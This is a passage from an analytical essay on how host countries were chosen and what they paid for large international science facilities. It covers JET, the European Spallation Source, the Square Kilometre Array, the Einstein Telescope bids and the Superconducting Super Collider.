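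In March 1977 the ministers narrowed the choice to Culham and Garching. Hansard (1977) records that some governments then insisted on settling how to organise the project before choosing where to build it, and rejected the proposed structure. Britain, which was bidding for Culham, was also running the negotiations because it held the presidency of the Council of Ministers for the first half of that year. It held talks with the other governments one at a time, but Europe's leaders failed to settle the matter when they met in London in June. Funding for the design team was due to run out at the end of that month.

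The ministers finally chose Culham in October 1977. They also agreed on the broad outlines of JET's management, and officials from the ten participating countries began drafting its statutes, according to Hansard (1978). The management agreement removed the obstacle governments had raised in March, but it doesn't explain why Culham beat Garching. Both sites already had fusion laboratories. Culham's clearest advantage was its design team, which might have lost people if it had moved or waited much longer.

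Using an existing laboratory therefore spared JET from starting on an empty site, but two national laboratories offered that advantage, so it could not settle the choice between them. Geneva was different because CERN's members had jointly paid for the equipment there. A German minister could defend choosing Geneva as protecting an investment that Germany had helped to make, but it was harder to defend Culham that way.

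### What the host paid

The Council of the European Communities (1978) adopted JET's statutes on 30 May 1978, with Culham as its seat. The Community paid 80% of the cost. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which owned the Culham site, paid 10% as host. The national fusion organisations, including the UKAEA, shared the last 10% in proportion to the Community money they received for their own fusion research.

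The host's supplement came to about 18.5 million European units of account, based on the original estimate of 184.6 million in 1977 prices. The host paid this on top of its ordinary share, as France and Switzerland later did with their extra payments for the LHC. The supplement was a slightly larger proportion of construction cost than those payments. France's extra cost for ITER was higher, at about 14% of the original estimate.

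### Two pay scales at one machine

The UKAEA lent staff to JET but remained their employer and kept them on British terms. Staff from the other members' laboratories became temporary employees of the Community, with better pay and pensions, so engineers doing the same work could earn very different salaries.

British staff at JET had separate terms because Community salaries would have left the UKAEA's own fusion researchers at Culham earning much less than former colleagues a short walk away. The UKAEA would then have had to raise its researchers' pay or risk losing them. The arrangement kept pay consistent within the UKAEA but made it unequal within JET.

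British staff at JET asked the Commission to hire them as temporary employees, and it refused. The European Court of Justice rejected their challenge in *Ainsworth v Commission and Council* on 15 January 1987, accepting that the host organisation's special position justified the difference in treatment. In 1996, the Court of First Instance held in *Henk Altmann and Margaret Casson v Commission of the European Communities* that circumstances had changed and the unequal treatment was no longer justified.

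Workers whom JET had hired through outside contractors then claimed compensation for the pay and benefits they had missed. In October 2004 the Court of First Instance (2004) ruled on a claim by Richard Eagle and 12 others, and on the same day it decided *Sanders And Others v Commission (Staff Regulations)*, brought by 95 claimants. It found that the Commission had acted unlawfully by not offering them Community contracts. In July 2007 it ordered the Commission to pay them almost £30 million, according to *£30m Damages against the Commission* (2007), a notice by Monckton Chambers, the barristers' chambers that claimed the victory. That averages roughly £275,000 each.

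Another 110 workers sued later and got nothing. The staff rules set no deadline for such claims, but the courts required claimants to act within a reasonable time. In December 2011, *Allen and Others v Commission (Appeal)* confirmed that this group had waited too long.

The Commission had to pay the damages, although the arrangement had mainly protected the UKAEA. Britain contributed only through its share of the Community budget, so taxpayers in the other member countries covered most of the bill. A single pay scale at JET would have avoided the claims, but the partners would have paid higher salaries from the start, and the laboratory next door would have found it harder to keep its staff.

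## Paying for the site: the European Spallation Source in Lund

The hosts of JET and the LHC paid supplements of no more than about 10% of the construction cost. Sweden and Denmark paid far more for the European Spallation Source (ESS), a neutron source on a greenfield site outside Lund, in southern Sweden. They promised almost half the construction cost, although they have only about 6% of the members' combined national income.

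Scientists use neutrons to see how atoms and molecules are arranged in a material. At the European Spallation Source, an accelerator will fire protons at a rotating tungsten wheel to knock neutrons out of the metal, a process physicists call *spallation* (ESS, 2026). The neutrons will then travel to separate instruments, where researchers will put their samples in the beam.

Europe wanted the machine partly because the United States and Japan had recently built spallation sources. Peter Allenspach, who chaired the search committee, said that all three bidders stressed how urgent it was to respond (*European Neutron Source to be based in Sweden*, Physics Today, 2009).

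### A vote that bound nobody

Lund competed with Bilbao in northern Spain and Debrecen in eastern Hungary. Denmark supported Lund, which is just across the strait from Copenhagen, and was to get the facility's data centre. The Lund campaign also lobbied abroad, and held a meeting in Prague a month before the decision. *ESS Scandinavia's Prague Round Table* (Långberg, 2009) afterwards reported broad acceptance that ministers would choose a site before the summer.

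At a closed meeting in Brussels on 28 May 2009, nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, supported Lund and one supported a rival, according to Banks (2009) in *Sweden wins race to host next-generation neutron source*. Labmate Online's *Lund to Host 1.3 Billion Euro Research Centre* (2009) lists seven countries for Lund and two more that voted with the majority, so two of the nine may simply have gone along with the likely winner.

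The vote chose a site but raised no money. Hallonsten (2012), in *In pursuit of a promise*, asks whether the ministers really decided to build ESS that night. Science|Business' *Red tape removed from Europe’s shared research facilities* reports that even a spokesman for the project's preparatory phase claimed only that it now had a mandate to move to final planning. Voting was probably easier than it would have been for ITER, because a government could support Lund without promising to pay for it.

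### What Spain and Hungary received

Talks on compensating the losing bidders failed before the vote, so Spain and Hungary had to negotiate after Lund won. Spain agreed to support Lund in return for developing key components in Bilbao, according to Wikipedia's *European Spallation Source*. Hungary gave up Debrecen's bid on 18 December 2009. ESS's *Hungary to be 14th Partner Country in European Spallation Source* reports that the Hungarian government recognises Lund as the site and promises components and money, but mentions nothing in return. Hungary did become a host of the Extreme Light Infrastructure, the multi-site laser project, but any link between that and its support for Lund is a guess.

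The Bilbao centre made a small contribution at first. An annex to ESS's *Statutes of the European Spallation Source ERIC* (2021) lists the design work that members contributed before construction. ESS-Bilbao's 13 items total €5.0 million, out of €44.8 million for all countries. Five of them, worth almost half of Bilbao's total, were "backup studies" of accelerator parts, which suggests that ESS wanted alternatives in case its preferred designs failed.

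ESS-Bilbao's later work was more important. According to the minutes of a CERN seminar, it was responsible for essentially all the components of the target station except the moderator, which slows the neutrons down. ESS announced that ESS-Bilbao had delivered the tungsten wheel with its shaft and drive unit. Hungary's contribution to the target station was a shielded cask for moving radioactive parts. ESS-Bilbao, which grew out of the losing bid, also represents Spain on the ESS council.

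Spain is paying for the ESS components it builds, as its in-kind contribution. Japan got a better deal over ITER, because Europe paid for the extra components that Japanese firms made and for half of the Broader Approach. Other ESS members also build components at home, so the only concession to Spain was letting it choose a prominent part of the machine to build. Japan could block the ITER decision until it was satisfied with the terms, whereas Spain could only refuse to join ESS.

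### Who promised what

The statutes cap construction at €1,843 million in 2013 prices. The percentages below are shares of that cap.

| Member | Contribution (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 645 | 35.0% |
| Denmark | 230 | 12.5% |
| Germany | 202.5 | 11.0% |
| United Kingdom | 184.3 | 10.0% |
| France | 147 | 8.0% |
| Italy | 110.6 | 6.0% |
| Switzerland | 64.5 | 3.5% |
| Spain | 55.3 | 3.0% |
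| Norway | 46.1 | 2.5% |
| Czech Republic | 36.9 | 2.0% |
| Poland | 33.2 | 1.8% |
| Hungary | 17.6 | 1.0% |
| Estonia | 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Not covered | 65.5 | 3.6% |

Sweden promised more than three times as much as Germany, whose economy is about six times larger. The pledges come to about €67 per Swede and €2.50 per German. Sweden, Denmark and Norway together cover almost exactly half of the cap, which suggests that the Scandinavian bidders began by promising to raise half the money in their own region.

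Denmark got surprisingly little on its own territory. The budget for the Copenhagen data centre was €32 million, about a seventh of what Denmark promised, and ESS planned to employ 60 to 65 of its 494 permanent staff there. Danish scientists and firms are close to Lund, though, which may have mattered more to the Danish government.

*An update from the European Spallation Source* (Deen, 2023) puts the two hosts' share of construction costs at 47.5%, which matches the table. An update for the project's advisory board (ESS, 2022) gives 49%. The higher figure is probably the hosts' share of the money that members had pledged, which totalled less than the cap.

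According to both sources, the hosts were meant to pay only 15% of running costs. Under the statutes, members will pay for operation in proportion to their use. The planned budget was €140 million a year in 2013 prices, of which the hosts would pay €21 million. ESS's *Report from the Council Chair* says that ESS began a new estimate after a review in 2023.

### How large is the premium?

The table applies the measures used for ITER to Sweden and Denmark combined, based on the €1,843 million budget. The income figure is approximate and uses 2013 market exchange rates.

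| Yardstick | Hosts' share as ordinary members | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares among 13 members | 15.4% | €591 million |
| National income | About 6% | About €765 million |
| Share of running costs | 15% | €599 million |
| Losing bidder's share (Spain's 3% for each host) | 6% | €764 million |

The largest estimate of the hosting premium for the European Spallation Source is only about 1.3 times the smallest, compared with more than five times for ITER. Sweden and Denmark are small countries that would have paid little as ordinary members by any measure, so between two-thirds and seven-eighths of their contribution was a premium for hosting.

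The higher figures are more convincing. Under equal shares, Denmark would have paid as much as Germany. The choice of site inflates the running-cost share, because Swedish and Danish researchers will probably use a machine in Lund more than they would have used one in Bilbao. Spain's share is weaker evidence than Japan's was for ITER, since nobody fixed the loser's terms in advance, but it gives almost the same result as national income.

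### Six years without binding pledges

After the vote, 14 countries joined a three-year design phase, according to ESS (2010). In February 2011 they signed a memorandum that recorded only that they intended to take part in construction, and they extended it in 2012 and 2014. Construction began in 2014. The founding members' contributions became part of the statutes only in August 2015, more than six years after ministers chose Lund.

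The host countries, Sweden and Denmark, covered the funding gap with their own cash. Between the start of 2013 and June 2015, Sweden paid €192.8 million and Denmark paid €67.6 million. The only other cash contribution ESS lists is €2.7 million from the Czech Republic, so the hosts supplied 99% of the cash. The other countries had mostly contributed design work.

Even then, the founding members' pledges left €305 million of the budget uncovered. Countries could join on the founders' terms for a year, after which new members would owe a special contribution towards money already spent. Britain joined in June 2016, before the deadline, and pledged €184.3 million. Spain joined in April 2018, almost nine years after losing the vote.

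### Who paid as costs rose

News reports in 2009 put the cost at between €1.3 billion and €1.5 billion. By 2013 the estimate was €1.843 billion, and inflation explains only part of the rise. If the hosts had already promised to pay 47.5% of the cost, the rise from Banks's figure of €1.48 billion would have added about €170 million to their share.

In July 2017 the project was at least €150 million over budget because of higher prices for concrete, steel, staff and earthquake insurance, according to Science|Business' *Spiralling bill for huge EU research neutron project sees schedule slip* (2017). The managers postponed full power, so ESS would open with a beam of 2 megawatts instead of the 5 in the original design. Early users would therefore have a weaker beam because of the overrun. The council avoided asking for more money, which would have needed every member's consent.

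The largest increase came in December 2021, when ESS (2021) announced a two-year delay and about €550 million in extra costs. It blamed the pandemic and technical problems. About €400 million of this was for operating the facility in 2026 and 2027. Members had expected to spend about €280 million, in 2013 prices, on running a finished machine in those two years. At least half of the €550 million was therefore money they would have paid anyway, but it would now fund construction instead of experiments.

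The delay also raised the awkward question of whether the hosts should pay their construction share of the €400 million, which would be €196 million, or their operating share, which would be only €60 million. The council agreed on a preliminary compromise under which the hosts' share would start high and fall towards 15%, while the other members' shares rose. If the hosts paid 49% of the €150 million for construction and 15% of the €400 million, they would owe about €134 million, roughly a quarter of the total. The true figure is probably higher, because their operating share was due to fall gradually.

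A year later all 13 members confirmed their contributions, subject to approval at home, according to ESS's *Council confirms important step towards funding of the additional costs*, which gives no national breakdown. Some governments could not pay straight away, so until they did, ESS planned to borrow from the European Investment Bank, a Nordic bank and Sweden's export credit company, using the signed agreements as collateral.

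The 2021 plan has since slipped too. In November 2025 a brief power failure damaged the moderator, and ESS considered installing a replacement that its partners were already making. The council had previously expected protons to hit the target in February 2026, according to ESS. In *European Spallation Source update*, Fragneto (2026) told the project's scientific advisers that this should now happen on 27 January 2027, and that the first users should arrive at the beginning of 2028. In 2011 the planners expected neutrons in 2018 or 2019 (*The European Spallation Source*, 2011).

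The goals for the end of construction in Fragneto's slides are also lower. The accelerator should be capable of 2 megawatts, but the team aims to demonstrate only about 0.5 megawatts by then, with six or seven instruments ready for users. The 2021 plan was to open with 15 instruments. Users again bear part of the burden, since they must wait longer for the full machine.

### Was the high offer worth it?

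The offer won Sweden and Denmark the site and allowed construction to start sooner. With almost half the budget promised, the hosts could pay for the first years of building while other governments decided whether to contribute. A host that had promised 15% could not have done that, and construction might have started much later. Some hosts make a large commitment and never find enough partners, but ESS eventually received pledges for 96% of its budget.

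Sweden and Denmark may still have offered more than they needed to, since Lund won by nine votes to one. But some of those nine governments may have preferred Lund because so much of its funding was already in place.

Other members can also infer from a high offer that the host badly wants the facility, so they can wait. The host's bargaining position weakens further once it has spent money on the project. Suppose ESS was worth €800 million to Sweden, which had promised €645 million. Before construction, Sweden should have refused to pay more than another €155 million. By mid-2015 it had spent €193 million that it could not get back, so it would have been worth paying up to €348 million beyond the original promise to finish the project. Partners who understood this could have held out for a larger Swedish share.

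The other members don't seem to have pushed the hosts very hard. They joined late, but the hosts' share of the original budget stayed at 47.5%, and in 2022 the other members accepted a growing share of the extra costs. By then many of them had spent years building components that were useless without a finished ESS, so they too would have lost if the project had collapsed. The hosts' weak position mainly led to delays and meant they had to put in cash early.

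The ESS statutes also protect the host better than ITER's treaty does. Members get votes in proportion to their construction contributions, which gives Sweden about 36%. A budget needs 67% of the votes to pass, so Sweden can block one alone. Euratom pays a larger share of ITER but needs an ally to block a budget there. The members share the cost of dismantling ESS up to a limit of three years' running costs, or about €420 million on the original plan. Sweden, as host state, pays anything above that, but dismantling was estimated to cost only €177 million.

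The hosts cannot make their partners deliver, and a veto over the budget is little help when a host's main worry is a late component from another country. The 2022 update says that in-kind partners "can only be influenced by peer-pressure" and that the other countries expect Sweden to take the lead.

The hosts' position may weaken further once ESS is running. The council must then reconsider how it divides the votes, and if it does so by share of running costs, Sweden and Denmark will together drop from about 49% of the votes to 15%. From 31 December 2026, members may also withdraw with three years' notice, on financial terms that the council sets. Sweden can withdraw too, but it would still have the buildings in Lund.

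## Building at two sites: the Square Kilometre Array and the Einstein Telescope

Spain and Hungary lost the neutron source and had to bargain for compensation afterwards. The countries behind the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a very large radio telescope, avoided picking a loser by building part of it on each bidder's site. European governments may do the same with the Einstein Telescope, a planned underground observatory for gravitational waves. The scientific case for splitting the Einstein Telescope is stronger than it was for the SKA, but its hosts would also depend on each other much more.

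### One telescope, two deserts

The SKA consists of many dishes and antennas. Computers combine their signals so that they work like one huge telescope. The array's name refers to the total collecting area its planners originally wanted. The site has to be almost free of radio transmissions, because a mobile phone nearby would drown out the faint signals from distant galaxies.

Argentina, Australia, China and South Africa offered sites, and in 2006 the project shortlisted Australia and South Africa. South Africa wanted to put the core of the telescope in the Karoo, a dry and thinly populated region, with outlying antennas in eight other African countries. Australia, bidding with New Zealand, proposed a core on a cattle station in the Murchison district of Western Australia, with outlying antennas as far away as New Zealand. During the contest, South Africa began building a smaller telescope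 with 64 dishes (MeerKAT) on its site, and Australia began building one with 36 (ASKAP). Both telescopes were useful in their own right, but they also made it more awkward for the project to turn either country down.

An independent advisory committee scored the two sites in early 2012, found both suitable and narrowly preferred southern Africa. In April the SKA's members asked a working group to look at using both sites, and on 25 May a majority chose to do so. The members acknowledged the committee's preference, whereas governments at CERN in 1967 had attacked the scores.

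In the first phase, South Africa was to get most of the dishes, which would join MeerKAT. Australia was to get some dishes to add to ASKAP, and all of the low-frequency antennas. In the second phase, all the new dishes would go to southern Africa and all the new low-frequency antennas to Australia.

The scientific argument for using two sites was based on frequency. The low-frequency antennas cover roughly 50 to 350 megahertz, a range that includes FM radio, so they benefit most from the Murchison's exceptional radio quiet. The dishes work at higher frequencies, where moisture in the air interferes more, so they benefit from the Karoo site's altitude, which is several hundred metres higher. The antennas and dishes also have separate receivers and processing, so they can work on different continents.

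This explains why the split did little harm to the science. It is weaker support for the claim that the split did much good, because being far from the dishes doesn't make the antennas work better. Until the spring of 2012 the project was looking for one site. South Africa's science minister, Naledi Pandor, said her government had hoped the members would follow the committee's advice, though she accepted the compromise.

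Two sites also cost more than one, since each needs its own power supply, data links, roads and maintenance staff. The first phase then had a budget of about €350 million, so if the duplication added 10%, the members would pay €35 million extra. But building at both sites meant they could use the dishes that both countries had already paid for.

In 2013 the members capped the cost of the first phase at €650 million, and in 2015 they cut the design to fit. They reduced the number of new dishes in South Africa from 190 to 133 and roughly halved the number of antennas in Australia. They postponed all the new Australian dishes, the only part of the plan they removed entirely from the first phase. Putting dishes in both countries had been the hardest part of the plan to justify on scientific grounds.

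### Why the shape decides the number of hosts

A gravitational wave slightly changes the distance between objects as it passes. To detect one, physicists send laser beams along two long arms and reflect them off mirrors at the ends. The Maastricht physicist Gideon Koekoek explains in *Einstein telescope debate* (Vels, 2026) that the beams normally cancel out when they meet again. If a wave moves the mirrors by a minuscule amount, the beams no longer cancel completely and some light appears.

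The original design for the Einstein Telescope is an underground triangle with 10 km sides. It contains three detectors, each using two of the sides as its arms. The alternative is two L-shaped detectors with 15 km arms, built hundreds of kilometres apart.

A single L-shaped detector measures only one combination of a gravitational wave's two polarisations (the two patterns in which a wave stretches and squeezes space), so it gives little information about where the wave came from. *Science with the Einstein Telescope* (2023), an earlier comparison of designs, concluded that a single L would not have a viable scientific case unless it belonged to a worldwide network of similar detectors. So if governments choose two Ls over the triangle, two candidates will win instead of one.

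| | Triangle | Two Ls |
|---|---|---|
| Host sites | 1 | 2 |
| Tunnel for the arms | 3 × 10 km = 30 km | 4 × 15 km = 60 km |
| Detectors | 3 | 2 |
| Combined length of all detector arms | 60 km | 60 km |

Each L needs 30 km of tunnel, as much as the whole triangle, so a region that hosts one L could get about as much digging work as a region that hosts the entire triangle. Building two Ls would double the amount of tunnelling to be paid for.

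### What the October comparison found

The governments' board for the Einstein Telescope asked for a comparison of the two designs and received it on 7 October 2026, according to Sardegna Live. More than 200 experts contributed. In *The Science Chapter of the Einstein Telescope Geometry Comparison Report*, Buonanno, De Lillo and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid favouring a candidate by placing their hypothetical detectors in the Atlantic Ocean, outside any country's economic zone. They then checked that moving the detectors to land did not change the results.

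They found that either design could do the planned science, but that the two Ls would do most of it better because longer arms produce stronger signals. Individual measurements would typically be tens of percent more precise, and the two Ls could measure a few times as many sources to a given precision. The advantage largely disappears at the highest frequencies.

The angle between the Ls also affects what they can detect. If builders rotate one by about 45° relative to the other, the pair measures both polarisations and is best at locating a source, which lets astronomers point ordinary telescopes at a collision while it is still glowing. Nearly parallel Ls are worse at locating sources than the triangle, but they are the best design for finding the faint background of waves from the early universe, because researchers search for it by looking for a signal that appears in both detectors.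 Buonanno and colleagues suggest about 30° as a compromise.

One of the two main replies from supporters of the triangle is that adding the outputs of its three detectors cancels any gravitational wave and leaves only noise, which could help researchers clean up their data. Buonanno and colleagues did not test this *null stream* against realistic glitches, so they may have underrated the triangle. But Jan Harms, one of the co-authors, had already told Starckx (2025), in *Physicists set to decide location for next-generation Einstein Telescope*, that different kinds of noise might be connected in ways that would spoil the null stream.

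The other reply is that detectors elsewhere will help locate sources, so Europe doesn't need to build a second site for that. When Buonanno and colleagues added Cosmic Explorer, a proposed American observatory, the differences between the designs shrank but the ranking stayed largely the same. It's also uncertain whether the United States will build it.

A more serious difficulty with the comparison is that the Ls not only are at separate sites but also have arms 50% longer than the triangle's. In the 2023 comparison, a triangle with 15 km sides had performed about as well as two 15 km Ls at 45°. Much of the Ls' advantage therefore comes from longer tunnels, which governments could also dig at a single site. A 15 km triangle would need 45 km of tunnel, compared with 60 km for the two Ls.

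Two distant Ls still have an advantage that longer arms can't provide, because their local vibrations are mostly independent. In a triangle, a passing lorry or a small earthquake shakes all three detectors, and the resulting noise can look like a background of gravitational waves. Buonanno and colleagues found that this problem prevents the triangle from being competitive in background searches below 40 hertz, the range in which the telescope is supposed to excel. How much this matters depends on the sites and on noise-reduction methods that nobody has yet demonstrated at the required level.

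The cost findings leave out civil engineering. According to the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics (2026), in *Gesucht*, the experts expect the triangle's instruments to cost more, which makes sense because it has three detectors and the other design has two. But the Ls need twice as much tunnel. If tunnels cost €20 million a kilometre, the extra 30 km would add €600 million, which could easily cancel the saving on instruments. The triangle's tunnels would probably be wider, because each has to hold the pipes of two detectors, so the difference might be smaller. The old estimate for the whole telescope was about €2 billion, which Variola, in *Geometry Comparison Report and the cost estimate*, calls "surely underestimated".

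The experts found neither design less risky overall. The triangle has more technical risks and the two Ls have more organisational ones, although the governance analysis rated the multi-site option slightly better on its balance of risks and opportunities. ANSA's *Einstein Telescope, la doppia L configurazione migliore rispetto al triangolo* reports that the two Ls were the most advantageous option overall, but this is the interpretation on the Italian bid's own website. The Max Planck Institute's summary is more cautious on every point except the science.

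Bruno, Oswald and De Lillo (2026), in *Einstein Telescope*, found that a third option, a triangle plus one distant L, would do significantly better than either official design if Europe's observatory worked alone. This is unsurprising, because it would need four detectors. The option is not officially under consideration, and even if governments could afford it, they would still need two hosts.

### Three candidates and their money

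| Candidate | Pledges for construction | Case for the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Meuse-Rhine (Dutch, Belgian and German border region) | €1.57 billion | Hard rock under a soft layer that dampens vibrations |
| Sardinia, Italy | Nearly €1 billion | Very little seismic activity and few people |
| Lusatia, in Saxony, Germany | None confirmed by June 2026 | Dry granite that mining companies mapped decades ago |

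The Meuse-Rhine total comes from a Dutch government announcement, Rijksoverheid's *Ministerraad benoemt speciaal gezant Einstein Telescope* (2026), and consists of €870 million reserved by the Netherlands, €500 million from Flanders and €200 million from Wallonia. The Italian figure comes from MeteoWeb's *Einstein Telescope, intesa fra Sassonia e Sardegna per 2 strutture gemelle* (2026). These are offers by would-be hosts, who are not obliged to pay the same amount for half a telescope or to help pay for one elsewhere.

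The Dutch government expects to earn back each euro three or four times over and to create about 2,000 jobs (Rijksoverheid, *Nederland, Duitsland en België slaan handen ineen voor Einstein Telescope*, 2025). The projected return is even higher than the usual multipliers for large facilities and should be treated with the same caution.

Germany has an interest in two of the candidates, since North Rhine-Westphalia supports the Meuse-Rhine bid and Saxony is proposing a site in Lusatia. In January 2026 the federal government was still weighing the two and hoped to decide within months, according to Radiocor's *Italia-Germania* (2026). Federal money would make Saxony's bid much more credible.

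Sardinia has the strongest position if governments choose two L-shaped detectors. On a map, it is about 1,200 km from each of the other candidates, the separation assumed in the October comparison. The Meuse-Rhine region and Lusatia are only about 600 km apart, so they fit that design less well as a pair. Italy can therefore choose between two partners, and each of them needs Italy. It has still kept its bid for the triangle open.

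### The alliances of 2026

The governments of Sardinia and Saxony moved first, agreeing in January to propose one L-shaped detector each, and on 17 July Italian and German research institutions signed an agreement to submit a joint bid, according to TU Dresden's *Einstein Telescope* (2026). The Meuse-Rhine group had favoured the triangular design, and a successful Sardinian-Saxon bid would have left it without a detector.

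In between, on 17 June, the leaders of Flanders and Saxony signed their own declaration. Belga's *Flanders and Saxony sign cooperation deal on Einstein Telescope bid* describes joint research and training, and a shared wish to see the telescope built well, wherever it goes. The declaration gave each side some assurance of a role if its bid lost, without creating a rival joint bid. Europe and Japan had similarly settled the non-host's terms for ITER before they named the host.

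The Dutch position changed in the autumn. By 3 October the science minister, Rianne Letschert, had asked the project office to study working with Italy and announced further research into an L-shaped detector, according to ANSA's *Einstein Telescope, l'Olanda torna in gioco e apre all'Italia*. This was four days before the board received the comparison of designs. She may have anticipated the experts' conclusion, or the Sardinian-Saxon alliance may have been reason enough.

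Italy and Saxony continued to present themselves as partners. Sardegna Live's *Einstein Telescope, sopralluogo a Sos Enattos* (2026) reports that their ministers visited the Sardinian site together on 3 November and cited the comparison in support of their bid. But that month the leaders of the Netherlands, Flanders and North Rhine-Westphalia wrote to their Italian counterparts proposing one L-shaped detector in the Voer area, on the Belgian-Dutch border, and the other in Sardinia. The Flemish broadcaster VRT revealed the letter, and Alto Adige's *Einstein Telescope, ipotesi di compromesso tra Olanda e Italia* relays its account. Neither article mentions an Italian reply.

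The letter offers Italy a partner with more money. Confirmed pledges for Sardinia and the Meuse-Rhine region total about €2.5 billion, while Sardinia and Lusatia have about €1 billion plus whatever Germany decides to contribute. To accept, Italy would have to abandon a signed agreement, though it could also use the letter to press Germany for a firm commitment.

At the end of November, the Meuse-Rhine project office began a feasibility study for the L-shaped design. BRF's *Einstein-Teleskop* describes plans for boreholes 400 to 450 metres deep, each taking about two and a half months, with seismic measurements to follow in February. The stated aim is to improve the region's chances of winning, and a hypothetical example shows why this is sensible. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments choose the triangle, and the region would win half the time under either design. Preparing both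 designs would then give it a 50% chance of hosting, compared with 15% if it prepared only the triangle.

Reports disagree about who will choose the site. Belga says an independent scientific committee will. L'Unione Sarda's *Einstein telescope, patto Italia-Germania per battere l’Olanda* says the governments' board will, which is more plausible because governments will have to pay. In January the board's members were Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Croatia, France, Greece, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom, with Germany and Austria as observers. Three of the members are bidding. At that time the board was due to decide in early 2027, but the latest reports give the second half of that year.

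The October comparison advises governments to choose the design first, on scientific and technical grounds, and the site afterwards. The two choices are not independent, which weakens this advice. Every member of the board knows which candidates each design would help, and the candidates have mostly favoured the design that suited their interests. Sardinia's supporters argued for two Ls when that gave them an ally, and the Meuse-Rhine group took up the L when the triangle began to look unlikely to win.

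### When a split is worth paying for

One way to tell whether a project has two sites for scientific or diplomatic reasons is to ask whether a single government paying for everything would still build at both. The United States did so with LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves. It had no foreign bidder to satisfy, but it built two L-shaped detectors 3,000 km apart because it needed both to tell a real signal from a local disturbance.

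The SKA does less well on this test. A single government might have put the antennas and the dishes on different sites if it already owned both, but it would have had little reason to develop two remote deserts from nothing. The Extreme Light Infrastructure does even worse, because planners split it mainly for financial and political reasons.

Splitting a facility between two sites can be worth the extra money if it secures agreement. The ITER members lost eighteen months to deadlock, and if €35 million had ended a similar dispute over the SKA, its members might reasonably have paid it. They should compare that sum with the price of compensating the loser in another way, such as the separate fusion projects that Japan received. A split is poor value when it duplicates expensive foundations, power lines and staff for little extra science, because the members pay for the duplication every year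 the facility runs.

Splitting may also fail to satisfy everyone. The Einstein Telescope has three candidates, so two L-shaped detectors would still leave one without a site. A single site would leave out two, but the one excluded from a split could resent it more, especially if it is Saxony and its partner has left it for a richer partner.

The largest danger is delay. The two halves of the SKA observe different things, so the dishes in South Africa can do useful work even if the antennas in Australia are late. Shared computing is similar, since one data centre can usually run without another. But the Einstein Telescope's two L-shaped detectors would depend on each other, at least until a comparable detector exists elsewhere. If each host has an 80% chance of finishing on time, and their problems are unrelated, the chance that both do is 64%.

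Each host could also exploit the other's dependence on its detector. Suppose Italy finishes its L while the other host runs short of money. Italy would then have a strong reason to pay part of its partner's bill, because its own tunnels would be worth much less without the second detector, and the partner would know it. Sweden was in a similar position after it began building the neutron source, but it controlled the site where the money was going. The governments would be wise to make binding commitments to both Ls before either host starts to dig.

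## When partners do not pay: the Superconducting Super Collider and the International Linear Collider

The disputes described at length so far all ended with governments choosing a site and starting to build, except the one over the Einstein Telescope, whose site is still undecided. Looking only at those cases would make almost any siting deal seem workable, so this section covers two particle colliders that failed in different ways. The United States chose a site for the Superconducting Super Collider and started digging, but could not get other countries to pay the share it expected of them. The International Linear Collider has had a full design since 2013 and a candidate site in Japan, but no government has agreed to host it.

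### Forty-three proposals and one winner

The Super Collider was to be an underground ring 87 km around, more than three times as long as the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The US Department of Energy invited proposals for sites in February 1987 and had received 43 by September. A committee of the national academies cut the list to eight by Christmas, according to Physics Today. New York then withdrew its site near Rochester because of local protests, which left seven.

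The states offered money as well as land. The Texas legislature authorised $1 billion in bonds to attract the collider. Senators from smaller states objected that only the largest states could afford such offers, and the Senate passed an amendment requiring the site to be chosen on its quality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to End Bidding War for $4.4-Billion Nuclear Project*. Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who proposed the amendment, also suggested withholding the choice of site, the Los Angeles Times' *Bizarre Marriage of Science, Politics* reported. Presumably he expected senators to keep voting for the collider's funding while their states still hoped to win it.

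On 10 November 1988 the energy secretary, John Herrington, announced that he preferred a site around Waxahachie, a small town south of Dallas. George H. W. Bush, an adopted Texan, had won the presidency two days earlier, and an Illinois senator called the decision political. Herrington denied it. His department's task force had rated the Texas site outstanding for geology, regional resources, setting and environment, while the Illinois site received the top rating in only two categories.

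Illinois had Fermilab, an accelerator laboratory whose machine could have served as the injector. The task force thought that this and other savings would come to between $473 million and $1 billion. A similar saving had settled CERN's contest in favour of Geneva. At Fermilab, though, the state would have had to acquire some 3,400 parcels of land, and opponents had already organised. Riordan (2016), a historian of the project, adds that the department could not have given an existing laboratory a project worth more than $5 billion without letting other states compete.

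Texas eventually agreed to provide $875 million, about 11% of the estimated cost of $8.25 billion. That share was close to the supplement that the UKAEA paid for hosting JET. Texas also avoided paying first. In 1989 an associate director of the new laboratory told The Scientist that federal construction money would trigger the state's matching funds (*House Vote On SSC Construction Funds Seen As Major Step*).

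### Did the losing states turn against it?

Many people expected support for the collider to weaken among members of Congress from the losing states. When California's bid failed, Vic Fazio, a congressman who had campaigned for the project, predicted "the usual reluctance you get when somebody else gets the prize", the Los Angeles Times article *California Bid for Collider Rejected* reported. After Texas won, House Republican leader Robert Michel of Illinois warned that members from the losing states might reconsider their support.

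The blog Nanopolitan (2012) reproduces the best-known account of what happened next, by Steven Weinberg, a physicist who had served on the Texas commission behind the bid. A senator told Weinberg that all 100 senators favoured the collider before the site was chosen, but that only two would afterwards. Weinberg thought this "wasn't far wrong", and recalled several members of Congress changing their position once their states were no longer in contention.

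The recorded votes don't support the senator's prediction. In 1989, after Texas had won, the House voted by more than three to one to go ahead with construction. The House vote in May 1990 was almost as favourable, according to *101st Congress > House > Vote 453* in Voteview's roll-call database. In three successive years, the Senate rejected attempts to cut off the money.

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against | Share in favour |
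|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | House | 331 | 92 | 78% |
| May 1990 | House | 309 | 109 | 74% |
| July 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 | 63% |
| June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 | 44% |
| August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 | 66% |
| June 1993 | House | 150 | 280 | 35% |
| September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 | 58% |
| October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 | 34% |

AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) records the last of these votes, which led to the cancellation. The questions put to members varied, and there was no comparable vote before the site was chosen, so some support may have disappeared right after the choice without showing up in the votes. But the large fall in House support came between May 1990 and June 1992, well after the other states had lost the contest for the site.

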